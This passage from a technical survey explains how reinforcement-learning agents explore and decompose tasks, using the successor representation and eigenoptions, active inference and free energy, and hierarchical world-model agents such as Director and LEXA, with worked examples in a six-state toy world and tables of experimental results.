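2. **Learn the representation.** It uses the recorded transitions to update M.
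3. **Derive a reward.** It calculates an eigenvector of M and rewards itself for increases along it.
4. **Learn an option.** It learns a policy that maximises this reward, along with where the policy can start and where it should stop.
5. **Explore further.** It adds the option to its available choices and begins again.

One tested algorithm, covering eigenoptions, adds one option per cycle and chooses the eigenvector's direction so that the option leads away from familiar states. In the six-state world, an agent that had spent its first trial in the left room and briefly entered state 4 would learn an option for returning to 4. From there it could easily discover 5 and 6.

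The experiment used the four-room grid with trials of 100 steps, too few to visit every state in one trial. The agent always started in the same corner and chose an option instead of a single action 5% of the time. Over 100 runs, it averaged 2,301 steps to visit every state, compared with 27,032 for an agent that only moved at random.

An earlier method, covering options, also repeats the cycle, but each option connects only two states, starting where the eigenvector's value is lowest and ending where it is highest. These options helped the agent get around when it had a complete map. When it had to learn the map from experience, they substantially increased the average time to travel between states, because the agent was rarely in the one state where an option could start. On ten tasks that rewarded reaching a goal, four eigenoptions sped up learning, while covering options didn't help.

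Learning many options takes time, so Machado and colleagues combined eigenoptions with the option keyboard, a method that makes new options from old ones without further learning. It combines several intrinsic rewards into a weighted sum. In each state, the agent uses this combined reward to value every action under each existing option, then takes the action with the highest value.

In the six-state world, adding the pattern that favours the right room to the one that favours the doorway gives (−0.83, −0.83, 0.21, 0.76, 0.10, 0.10). The combined option stops at state 4, where a bottleneck theory would also place a subgoal. In the four-room grid, exploring better than a random walk took 4 eigenoptions with the keyboard, compared with 12 without it. Machado and colleagues generated options from every combination of the weights −1, 0 and 1, so the method adds possible subgoals without selecting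 one.

### A bonus for unfamiliar states

An unfinished map can also reward exploration directly. Each row of M starts at zero and grows towards the same total, so the row for a rarely visited state still has a small sum. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018) adds a bonus of β/‖M(s)‖₁, where ‖M(s)‖₁ is the sum of the row for s and β sets the weight. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the bonus is 10β after the first visit to a state if the next state is also new. Once the map is complete, the bonus is 0.1β for every state, so it no longer favours one over another.

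To explain why this works, they analyse a simplified map M̃ built from visit counts. If n(s) is the number of visits to s, they prove that

γ/(n(s) + 1) − γ²/(1 − γ) ≤ (1 + γ) − ‖M̃(s)‖₁ ≤ γ/(n(s) + 1)

Both bounds fall as visits accumulate. But with γ = 0.9 they are 8.1 apart, while the term that depends on the visit count is at most 0.9. The theorem therefore gives an intuition for the bonus more than a guarantee, and the main support for the bonus comes from experiments.

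In RiverSwim, a six-state problem with a small reward nearby and a much larger one that is hard to reach, the bonus raised the average return over 5,000 steps from 24,770 to 1,213,544. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtained about 2.96 million with a similar map that also accounts for rewards. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to find keys and open doors, Machado and colleagues' agent scored 1,395, while an otherwise similar agent without the bonus or the extra networks scored 0. In Gravitar, Machado and colleagues' agent scored 457, below the other agent's 1,078.

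The bonus and the eigenoptions use different properties of the map. The bonus depends on how much of each row the agent has learned, so it loses its effect when the map is complete, which is when the eigenvectors are most accurate. The bonus also doesn't distinguish an informative state from a merely unfamiliar one. In a map of positions alone, reading the sign doesn't change where the agent can go, so the agent has no more reason to visit the sign than any other state.

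### Learning when to use an option

In most of these experiments, the agent used options to explore but didn't learn how useful each option was for its task. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, tested whether learning this would help. They gave agents 6 eigenoptions in a four-room grid or 24 in a nine-room grid, calculated in advance from a complete map. Across 100 runs per layout, agents that learned the value of their options usually reached the goal faster than agents that used the same options only to explore. They also usually did better than agents with options for reaching doorways.

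A second experiment separated learning from exploration. During training, the agents took only single actions but updated the value of every option that would have taken the same action. In tests where they could use the options, agents with eigenoptions improved faster at first than those with doorway options. The eigenoption agents could also keep taking indirect routes for longer, because the best route between rooms always passes through a doorway but may not pass through the state where an eigenoption ends.

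The results were less reliable when agents discovered a new option every 1,000 steps. Learning option values helped in four rooms and improved the median result in nine, but a few runs went badly. In these runs, an agent could get close to the goal and then choose an option that led away from it, and it took too few single actions to find the goal. A wrong option value does more harm than a wrong action value because the agent follows an option for many steps. When the agents saw the grid as an image, learning option values helped slightly in nine rooms and not at all in four, even though the options still came from an exact map.

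### From grids to Atari games

A table with a row for every state is impossible when the agent sees images, so larger systems learn successor features instead. These predict the discounted total of each feature that a network extracts from an image. In 2017, Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues trained a network to learn such features from raw pixels. Earlier that year, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling had derived 1,024 options from the Atari console's memory. One option scored 28 points in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, without using the game's reward. The researchers found it by examining all 1,024 afterwards.

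In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) run the whole cycle on images while the agent plays. Their agent, Wayfarer, has one network that learns the leading eigenvectors, a second that learns ten options from them, and a third that learns from the game's reward when to use an option and when to take a single action.

An agent that learns from images can mistake any slow change for the layout of its world. The random pictures on the six-state world's screen cause little trouble, because a pattern that depends only on the current picture has λ = 0 and a factor of 1 in M. But suppose a lamp on the wall switches between red and green with a probability of 1% at each step. The contrast between red and green has λ = 0.98 and a factor of 8.47, above the 3.52 for the rooms. The agent would then learn an option for changing the lamp, even though it can't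 control the lamp.

Lintunen and Machado found this problem in Freeway, where the leading pattern tracked the two slowest cars. They countered it by also training the network as an inverse model, which predicts the agent's first action from two images several steps apart. The leading pattern then tracked the player's position on the road. With this change, the map partly reflects what the agent can control, as well as which states follow which.

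The tests of Wayfarer covered ten difficult games, with five runs of 200 million frames each. The table gives median scores for three of the games where Wayfarer did well and two where it did badly. Rainbow and IQN are established agents without options. DreamerV3, the world-model agent, plays several copies of a game at once.

| Game | Wayfarer | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
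| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,108 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 |
| Private Eye | 40,468 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 |
| Venture | 1,625 | 0 | 692 | 0 |
| Beam Rider | 5,168 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 |
| Skiing | −29,730 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 |

Much of the gain came from the options. After 100 million frames, the full agent's median score across the games, relative to a human player, was 2.51 times that of the version without options. The mean was only 1.21 times as high, so the benefit varied a lot between games. Options learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also worked in rooms the agent had never seen, where they took the player down ladders and past deadly skulls.

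Wayfarer provides less evidence about where tasks divide. Its options stop with probability 0.2 at every step, wherever the agent is, so they last five steps on average. The map gives each option a direction but, unlike in the grids, doesn't determine where it ends. Kotamreddy and Machado also found it difficult to define good stopping conditions with neural networks, because errors in the estimated values can make an option stop too early or too late.

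### What one map can share

The successor representation is a good example of a shared representation, at least for exploration and decomposition. The same table can produce a novelty bonus, options that reach distant places, and a boundary between two rooms. One experiment with Wayfarer comes close to testing whether exploration and decomposition depend on the same map. Lintunen and Machado damaged the map by removing the training that focuses it on what the agent controls. Overall performance fell, but they didn't measure the effects on exploration and decomposition separately.

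The map also depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose an agent in state 3 or 4 crosses the doorway 90% of the time instead of one time in three. The second eigenvector becomes about (0.50, 0.50, 0.03, −0.03, −0.50, −0.50). Crossing the doorway now earns only 0.07, while stepping between a doorway state and the far part of its room earns 0.46. The two doorway states have almost merged into a middle region, even though the walls haven't moved. So when an agent changes its behaviour by adding options, it also changes the map from which it derives the next ones.

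The map alone is not enough for goal formation, because it provides only M in v = Mr, and the reward r has to come from elsewhere. Wayfarer uses the game's score to decide which options to choose. In Pitfall!, it learned options for crossing a deadly puddle and climbing out of holes, but its score never became positive. Some active-inference agents also use successor representations, with preferences in place of the reward.

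## A single formula for perception, curiosity and action

Active inference replaces the reward with preferences, which the agent holds in its model of the world alongside its beliefs about what is there. The theory grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes living systems as acting to keep their observations unsurprising. If the theory is right, perception, curiosity and purposeful action all follow from a single objective, minimising free energy.

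### Free energy in perception

Let o be an observation and s the hidden state behind it, such as where the prize is. The agent has a generative model p(o, s), which gives the probability of every combination of the two, and beliefs q(s) about the state. Its variational free energy is

F = E_q[log q(s) − log p(o, s)]

Writing p(o, s) as p(s | o) p(o) turns this into

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

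The last part is the surprise of the observation, which the agent can't change by revising its beliefs. The divergence is never negative, so F is smallest when the beliefs match the answer from Bayes' rule, and it then equals the surprise. Writing p(o, s) as p(o | s) p(s) instead gives

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[log p(o | s)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from its prior beliefs. The second, accuracy, measures how well the new beliefs explain what it saw.

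Suppose the sign in the six-state world is right nine times in ten and points to state 6. An agent that keeps its 50–50 beliefs has a free energy of 1.74 bits. If it becomes certain of state 6, its free energy is 1.15 bits. If its beliefs are 90–10 in favour of state 6, its free energy is exactly 1 bit, which is the surprise of a reading that had an even chance of appearing. Minimising free energy thus leads the agent to trust the sign as much as the sign's reliability justifies.

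### From perception to plans

To compare plans, the agent has to average over observations it hasn't made yet. It also needs preferences, which active inference represents as a probability distribution p̃(o) that is high for outcomes the agent wants. For one future step of a plan π, the expected free energy is

G(π) = E[log q(s | π) − log p̃(o, s)]

where the average covers the states and observations that the agent predicts under the plan. The derivation that Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, set out amounts to three steps.

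1. Write p̃(o, s) as p(s | o) p̃(o), so that the preferences concern only observations: G = E[log q(s | π) − log p(s | o) − log p̃(o)].
2. Replace the exact answer p(s | o) with the beliefs q(s | o, π) that the agent expects to hold after the observation: G ≈ E[log q(s | π) − log q(s | o, π)] − E[log p̃(o)].
3. Recognise the first average as a KL divergence with its sign reversed: G ≈ −E[D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[log p̃(o)].

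The divergence is the expected information gain, and the other term scores how well the expected outcomes match the agent's preferences. A plan with low expected free energy does well on the two combined. The preferences set the balance between the terms, since the formula has no separate weight for it. If p̃ makes one outcome twice as probable as another, the difference is worth 1 bit, as much as a reliable sign. Making the preferences more sharply peaked therefore makes the agent less willing to spend time on learning.

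Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, distinguish three things an agent can gain information about. In the six-state world, it could learn where the prize is (a state), how often each picture appears (a parameter of its model), or whether the pictures depend on anything else (the model's structure). They added the term for structure partly with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. Their agent already has a model of the game but doesn't know what counts as a correct response, so it treats each possible rule as a hypothesis and picks the observations that best distinguish them. This partly explains how an agent could work out what counts as winning, although the agent starts with a preference for being correct.

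### The sign and the screen

Suppose again that the sign is always right, and that the agent in state 3 knows the odds of the pictures but not where the prize is. It has no preference among the observations one step away, and its uncertainty about the prize is 1 bit. The sign would remove that uncertainty, a gain of 1 bit, while the screen would leave it unchanged, even though each picture brings 3 bits of surprise.

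A second way to split expected free energy shows where the 3 bits go. Information gain can also be written as H(o) − H(o | s), and substituting this gives

G(π) = D(q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)) + E[H(o | s)]

The first term, risk, is the distance between expected and preferred observations. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain observations remain when the state is known. In the screen example, the variety of the pictures lowers risk by 3 bits, and their randomness raises ambiguity by 3 bits.

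| Next state | Uncertainty about the observation | Ambiguity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (screen) | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 (sign) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 (doorway) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Many active-inference agents choose each plan with probability proportional to 2^(−G), where G is in bits. Such an agent would go to the sign half the time and to each of the other two states a quarter of the time. An agent that always takes the best plan would go straight to the sign. Either way, the sign has no value after one reading, so the agent avoids the trap that agents driven by prediction error fall into.

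But whether the agent escapes depends on how the modeller describes the screen. The calculation above treats the picture as noise in the observation. The complete description of the world, with its 96 combinations, treats the current picture as part of the hidden state. An agent with that model starts each visit with 3 bits of uncertainty about the picture and resolves all of it by looking. The ambiguity falls to zero, the screen is worth 3 bits every time, and the agent is trapped again. To avoid this, the modeller has to leave passing details out of the state or reward only information about things that last.

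### One divergence for many motives

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, go further and try to derive most known intrinsic rewards from a single divergence. Let x be everything the agent senses, past and future, and let z be a latent variable, which can stand for the agent's beliefs, its actions or its skills. The actual distribution p(x, z) describes what happens, and the agent can change parts of it by learning and acting. The target τ(x, z) describes what should happen. The agent minimises

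D(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)) = E[log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log τ(x) − log τ(z | x)]

Grouping the terms gives

D(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)) = E[D(p(x | z) ‖ τ(x))] − E[log τ(z | x) − log p(z)]

The first part keeps the agent's inputs close to the preferred ones. The second part is at most the mutual information between x and z, for the same reason that an imperfect inverse model underestimates empowerment. The choice of z and τ determines which familiar reward results.

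**Information gain.** Let z be w, the unknown facts about how the world works, and let τ be a world model that contains w. Hafner and colleagues split the information term at the present moment. For inputs that the agent has already received, x_<, the result is the variational free energy from before, so the agent fits its beliefs to its data. For the inputs still to come, the term is

E[log τ(w | x) − log p(w | x_<)]

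which compares what the agent will believe about w after the future inputs with what it believes now. With an accurate model, this is the expected information gain about w. If w is the location of the prize, reading the sign is worth 1 bit.

**Empowerment.** Let z be the agent's actions a, and let τ contain a reverse predictor, τ(a | x), that guesses the actions from the inputs. The information term becomes

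E[log τ(a | x) − log p(a)]

which is the inverse-model estimate of empowerment, extended to whole sequences of actions and inputs. Replacing the actions with a skill code that stays the same for several steps gives the reward for recognisable skills that DIAYN uses. If the target instead treats actions and inputs as independent, the information term disappears and the agent merely keeps its actions random while pursuing reward.

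These derivations establish that each reward is a term in the divergence, but an agent that minimises the whole divergence may behave quite differently from one that maximises the term. The reason is an identity that Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, use to analyse the framework:

D(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)) = D(p(x) ‖ τ(x)) + E[D(p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x))]

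When the reverse predictor is perfect, the last term is zero and z drops out of the formula. Suppose the agent in state 3 has no preference among the 11 observations one step away: eight pictures, two readings of the sign and one view of the doorway. It minimises the divergence by making all 11 equally likely, so it goes to the screen 8 times in 11. An agent that maximised only the empowerment term would choose each of its three moves equally often. To get that behaviour, a designer has to change the target or drop the first part of the formula.

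Hafner and colleagues ran no experiments, but point to the success of existing methods such as DIAYN and Plan2Explore. Those methods each optimise one or two terms of the combined objective, so their success is evidence for the separate rewards more than for the combination.

### Where curiosity enters the formula

Millidge and colleagues also question whether free energy explains why agents seek information. They distinguish two ways to pursue preferences p̃(o). An evidence objective maximises E[log p̃(o)], so the agent heads for the most preferred outcome. A divergence objective minimises D(p(o | a) ‖ p̃(o)), so the agent tries to match the full range of preferred outcomes. The two differ by the entropy of future observations, which the divergence objective rewards. That entropy is H(o | s) plus the information gain, so rewarding it also rewards curiosity. Most reinforcement learning objectives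 are evidence objectives, which would explain why designers usually have to add curiosity separately.

The distinction also fits a habit that economists have found puzzling. If one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%, someone maximising reward should always choose the first. Yet people often choose the second about 10% of the time, as an agent with a divergence objective would. They get less reward this way when the odds never change, but Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may make up for the loss when the odds do change.

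Expected free energy doesn't clearly belong to either class, and Millidge and colleagues find that it bounds each objective only under certain conditions. In the risk-and-ambiguity form, it is the divergence objective plus an ambiguity term, which keeps the agent away from the screen. An agent with the divergence objective alone would treat the pictures' 3 bits of entropy as a benefit.

Another difference is that perception minimises the distance between the agent's old and new beliefs, while planning maximises the expected distance. A critic can therefore argue that free energy explains perception, but that planning uses a different quantity, defined to include curiosity.

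Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, offer a reply. They prove that an agent can plan by minimising an ordinary variational free energy if its model contains three additional "epistemic priors". One favours plans that could lead to many different states, another favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that would teach the agent something about its model's parameters. With these priors in place,

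F = E[G(u)] + complexity + constant

where u is a plan and complexity is the cost of departing from the original model. Planning and perception then minimise the same kind of quantity, so one inference procedure can handle both.

The priors are unusual, though, because each depends on beliefs that the agent is still working out. The solution therefore has to be consistent with priors that change along with it. Nuijten and colleagues also acknowledge that they constructed the priors to make the sum equal expected free energy. The proof shows that one formula can contain curiosity, but it gives no independent reason for including it.

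### Plans that can react

Nuijten and colleagues' experiments show that the method of optimising the formula also matters. Standard active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, which causes problems in the version of the six-state world where a wrong guess ends the trial. Suppose the agent in state 3 has preferences only about how the trial ends, with a probability of 0.9 for finding the prize and 0.1 for missing it. Going straight to state 6 brings 1 bit of information and an even chance of the prize, so G = −1 + 1.74 = 0.74 bits. Reading the sign and then going to state 6 regardless brings the same information and the same chance, so the two plans tie. If the agent can plan to follow the sign, it finds the prize every time and G falls to −1 + 0.15 = −0.85 bits.

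The first of the three experiments is a T-maze, where a cue shows the agent which of two arms holds a reward. In the Reactivity Maze, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1 by reaching the correct one of two goals. A cue shows which goal is correct, but the agent moves from the cue to a random place and has to choose its next move based on where it lands. In DoorKey, the agent sees only the 3 by 3 area around it and has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates over 200 trials for each maze and 100 for DoorKey.

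| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Preferences, with a correction for over-optimistic planning | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Sophisticated Inference (models how beliefs will change) | 100% | 94% | too large to run |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 100% | 61% | too large to run |

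Neither method without an information term ever visited the cue in the two smaller mazes, so the term matters there. The agent that scored fixed plans visited the cue in only 66% of Reactivity Maze trials, because it couldn't take into account that it could react to what it learned. In DoorKey, the epistemic priors didn't change the success rate, and the agent with them took slightly longer, 30.7 steps against 27.3. The agent could spot the key and door on its way, without a special trip for information.

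### Slower layers

Expected free energy ranks plans, but it doesn't divide them into parts. In active inference, the generative model provides the hierarchy. An upper layer has states that change slowly, and each of them sets the expectations for a sequence of states in the layer below. In the six-state world, the upper layer could have just two states, "left room" and "right room". Selecting "right room" makes states 4 to 6 the expected states in the lower layer, which then plans single moves to reach them. The upper layer takes its next step only after the lower one has finished. Both layers use the same formula, but a person or some other process still has to choose rooms as the upper-level states.

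Rangarajan and Rao derive the layers from a successor representation, and to their knowledge they are the first to have an active-inference agent learn both the higher-level states and the actions that connect them. Their agent first explores at random and groups states with similar futures into clusters. When it crosses from one cluster to another, the state where it lands becomes a target, and the agent learns an option for getting there. With two clusters in the six-state world, crossing from 3 to 4 would give it the option "leave the left room", which ends in state 4. It then values states in both layers with

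ν(s) = Σ M(s, s′) G(s′)

which is v = Mr with expected free energy in place of the reward.

On a 9 by 9 grid with a winding path, this hierarchical agent reached the goal consistently after about 750 training episodes, while the same agent without the upper layer still failed after several thousand. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from reward, did better than the single-layer agent but worse than the hierarchical one. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the hierarchical agent made 8 planning decisions, while the single-layer agent made 105. The largest tests were simulated mazes in which the agent pushes a ball through continuous space. Rangarajan and Rao divided this space into small squares.

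| Maze | Open squares | Goals reached with two layers | Goals reached with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | about 220 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium | about 416 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Large | about 736 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

These are good results for the hierarchy, but free energy contributed little to them. When the agent observes its state exactly, it has nothing to learn about where it is, and Rangarajan and Rao note that expected free energy then reduces to expected reward. Clustering the successor map determined where behaviour divided, and the researchers set the number of clusters by hand. Also, none of the baselines was hierarchical.

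One experiment did use the rest of the formula. In a grid of five rooms, the shortest route to the goal passed through a room where the agent's observations of its own position were unreliable. When the noise was strong enough, the agent took a longer route to avoid that room. An agent seeking prediction error would have been attracted to it. The noise level at which the agent changed its route depended on the rewards and the penalty for each step, so here too the designers set the balance between information and reward by choosing those numbers.

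### Goals in the priors

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) observe that designers generally have to specify an active-inference agent's preferences in advance, because these agents usually can't learn what they should do. They also found that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how the choice of preferences affects learning.

To study this, Torresan and colleagues gave agents a 3 by 3 grid, with a start in one corner and a goal in the opposite one. Each agent had four moves, which makes 256 plans, six of which reach the goal. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one state, while "soft" preferences spread it according to distance. Some agents also had a different preferred state for each time step, in effect a list of subgoals. The team trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

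With hard preferences and subgoals, every agent reached the goal from the eighth episode on. Agents with soft preferences and subgoals learned more slowly and sometimes failed later. Without subgoals, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of the agents reaching the goal in most episodes. But the agents without subgoals eventually discovered all six routes and learned more about how their moves worked, while those with subgoals kept to one path. In this world, decomposition improved performance but reduced exploration, and the designer supplied the subgoals.

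Defenders of the theory reply that reinforcement learning also needs someone to supply a reward, so active inference is no worse in this respect. Friston and colleagues also describe preferences as constraints that reflect the outcomes characteristic of a given kind of system. This makes sense for an animal, whose body and evolutionary history determine what it needs to survive, but it helps less with an artificial agent, whose designer chooses its characteristic outcomes.

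Hafner and colleagues suggest using a flexible world model as the target, so that the agent seeks surroundings it can learn to predict and task rewards become optional. The agent's preferences would then come from the kinds of pattern the model can represent. This could produce interesting behaviour in a rich environment, but every part of the six-state world is easy to predict, so such an agent would have no particular reason to collect the prize.

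The freedom to choose a target also makes the general claim hard to refute. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that without limits on the target their framework "can describe any system". Any policy scores perfectly if the target is the behaviour it already produces, as with a reward defined after the fact. They present the framework mainly as a way to compare and design objectives, which doesn't require it to be refutable. One could test their further hypothesis, that intelligent agents use especially flexible models as their targets, by fixing the target before observing the agent.

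### Beyond small worlds

Most of these experiments use tiny environments because the calculations grow quickly. Nuijten and colleagues' full table of beliefs had 180,256 entries for a T-maze with five locations and a four-step plan. In their other two experiments, they stored separate beliefs for each time step, so the size grew only in proportion to the plan's length.

Another solution is to train a policy on expected free energy so that the agent doesn't have to compare plans. Friston and colleagues argue that "one cannot learn to be curious", because the value of information depends on beliefs that keep changing. But *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) describes a policy trained in roughly this way. After each observation, the agent receives a reward based on how far its beliefs moved, plus an extrinsic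 reward and a bonus for varied movements. The policy learns from the total by a form of Q-learning. Because it acts on the model's running summary of what the agent has sensed, the policy can respond differently as the agent's beliefs change.

Tinker and colleagues simulated a robot with two wheels, an arm, a 16 by 16 pixel camera and 16 touch sensors. It learns to follow commands such as "watch red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five objects give 180 possible commands. They trained ten robots on 60 of these and tested them on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with curiosity about all their senses carried out 85.1% of the new commands, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds, so curiosity roughly halved the training needed to reach a similar success rate.

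A tutor set each robot's goals by giving it commands, and the robot received a reward for achieving them. Whenever a robot happened to perform another action on the researchers' list, the tutor named that action too. The most curious robots also received a reward for learning from the tutor's words, so their curiosity drew them towards actions that the researchers had already named.

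## World models that plan at several time scales

A single world model could support all three abilities even if no single reward does. The agent has something to learn where the model predicts poorly, so prediction errors can guide exploration. If one level of the model predicts several steps at a time, each of its predictions gives the agent a possible subgoal. The model also represents every situation as a point in latent space, and any of those points can be a goal. In the six-state world, the agent would go to the sign because it is uncertain. A level that predicts two moves at a time could offer state 4 as a subgoal when the agent starts from state 1, and the latent state for "in 6, with the prize in view" could be the final goal.

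This would be a shared representation, not a shared objective. The model doesn't determine how much its errors should count, how far apart the stopping points should be, or which latent state is worth reaching, so every design needs another way to decide them.

### LeCun's blueprint

The best-known plan for such an agent comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn to represent the world and plan actions at several levels of abstraction. He wanted intrinsic objectives, not external rewards, to drive their behaviour. In slides for a talk that spring, LeCun (2022) divided the agent into six modules. Perception estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts future states, and the cost module computes the agent's "discomfort". The actor searches for the actions with the lowest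 predicted cost, a short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

The cost module combines a built-in intrinsic cost, like pain or hunger, with a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun proposed building the world model as a hierarchy of joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA predicts the latent representation of the next observation instead of its pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the next picture on the six-state world's screen. Higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, and the agent plans from the top level down.

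LeCun's blueprint didn't specify how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, and left that question to later work. The designer has to decide what goes into the intrinsic cost. It could include curiosity, but the rest of the architecture doesn't require it. The blueprint was a position paper and didn't present a working system that learned several levels of prediction and used them to plan.

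### A manager and a worker

An agent from the same year, Director, put simple forms of all three abilities into one working system. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, built it from five parts:

1. A world model compresses what the agent has seen into a list of 1,024 numbers, s_t, and learns to predict the next list from the agent's action.
2. A goal autoencoder compresses s_t further, into a code of eight symbols with eight possible values each. That allows 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, codes. A decoder turns any code back into a full latent state.
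3. Every eight steps, a policy called the manager picks a code, and the decoder turns it into a goal g.
4. A second policy, the worker, sees s_t and g and chooses the actions for those eight steps. It earns (g/m) · (s_{t+1}/m), where m is the length of whichever vector is longer.
5. The manager earns the task reward plus an exploration bonus, ‖dec(z) − s_{t+1}‖², where z is the code for the new state and dec(z) is the decoder's reconstruction of it. After rescaling, the task reward has a weight of 1 and the bonus 0.1.

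The worker's reward is highest when the state matches the goal in both direction and length. A state with the right direction but half or twice the goal's length earns 0.5 instead of 1. Both policies learn from sequences generated by the world model. Each sequence is 16 steps long and contains only two of the manager's decisions, so a learned value estimate accounts for rewards after that.

Director's exploration bonus is high for unfamiliar states because the autoencoder has had little training in compressing them. This makes it more like random network distillation than prediction error. The bonus for the six-state world's screen should soon fade, since eight pictures fit easily into 16.8 million codes. But a screen of random static contains more detail than the code can hold, so the bonus there might never disappear.

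Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot sees through its own camera and gets a reward only while it is at the goal. DreamerV2, an agent with a world model but no hierarchy, learned only the smallest maze. Plan2Explore, which adds a reward for ensemble disagreement at every step, often made the robot flip over and mastered none. Director learned all four mazes. In another test, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and got no reward until it finished. Plan2Explore earned some reward with four pads and none with six, while Director found the correct order with any number from three to six.

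The world model can turn latent goals back into images, so people can see which goals the manager sets. In one maze, the first goal was a purple wall in the middle and the next was the reward object. In Crafter, a survival game, the goals showed more wood and stone in the inventory and, at nightfall, a cave to hide in. In Pong, the manager hardly decomposed the task, since it only set a higher score as the goal and left the rest to the worker.

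Hafner and colleagues also varied which level received the exploration bonus. In the maze, the agent learned successfully only if the manager received it. Giving it to the worker as well made performance worse, because the robot's leg movements became too chaotic. This fits Nachum and colleagues' earlier finding that much of the benefit of hierarchy comes from better exploration. It also counts against the idea that a layered world model is enough to produce curiosity, since the version without the bonus had the same layers and failed.

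Director's way of dividing tasks is also partly arbitrary. The manager changes its goal every eight steps, whether or not the worker has reached it. It often learns to choose the most distant goals the worker can reach, and it uses fewer intermediate goals as the worker improves. No trip in the six-state world needs more than three moves, so a well-trained manager could set state 6 as the goal directly, and the doorway would have no special role. The manager chooses its own goals, but the task reward and the bonus determine how valuable each one is.

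*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) addresses the fixed interval. An agent with a limited budget must decide how long to pursue a subgoal as well as which one to pursue. Director also has to imagine many single steps to find out where a subgoal would lead, whereas the new agent predicts the result in one jump. Its training makes the length of the jump in latent space reflect how long the subgoal usually takes. The agent searches through sequences of subgoals and sets a budget for the one it chooses. It outperformed strong baselines on problems such as planning routes over several days, but it still learns from a task reward and chooses from a fixed number of learned subgoals.

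### An explorer and an achiever

A year before Director, *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXA, which uses a world model for curiosity and goal-reaching without any task reward. LEXA trains two policies on one model, an explorer and an achiever. The explorer earns the same reward as Plan2Explore. The achiever receives an image as its goal and learns to reproduce the situation it shows. Its practice goals are drawn at random from all the images the agent has seen, so the explorer's discoveries give it new goals to practise.

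The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the goal. Similarity in latent space worked well for reaching body poses but not for moving objects, because the robot could score well by putting its arm in the right place and ignoring the object. Mendonca and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the number of steps between two images and rewarded the achiever for reducing that number. Moving a kettle takes more steps than moving the arm, so this measure gives the kettle more weight.

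After training, LEXA received 40 test goals as images across four simulated robot environments and attempted them without further learning. In a kitchen, it moved a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet to match a single image. The comparison methods did much worse. Some explored too little, and others used LEXA's explorer but still didn't learn to reach goals reliably.

LEXA has no manager, so it doesn't divide a long trip into parts. Its goal formation is also minimal, since it draws goal images at random and treats them all alike. In the six-state world, the achiever would practise reaching each of the eight pictures on the screen, although it can't control which one appears. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) replaced the random practice goals with goals chosen so that the agent would explore well after reaching them. *Dr. Strategy* (2024) describes a combination of LEXA and Director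 with four policies, a manager and a worker each for the explorer and the achiever. Later world-model agents, including those in the comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, also explored first and learned tasks afterwards.

### Planning with a slower model

In 2026, researchers began using world models that had learned without rewards to plan hierarchically. Given an image of the goal, these planners search for actions whose predicted result matches it in latent space, with no manager to train.

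*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) added a slower model to three existing planners of this kind. The slower model predicts the result of a "macro-action", a short code for a series of actions. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the first state it predicts on the way becomes the lower planner's target. Both models use the same latent space, so the lower planner can compare its predictions directly with that target.

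| Task | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm, moving a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot arm, moving a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm, opening and closing drawers | 30% | 70% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
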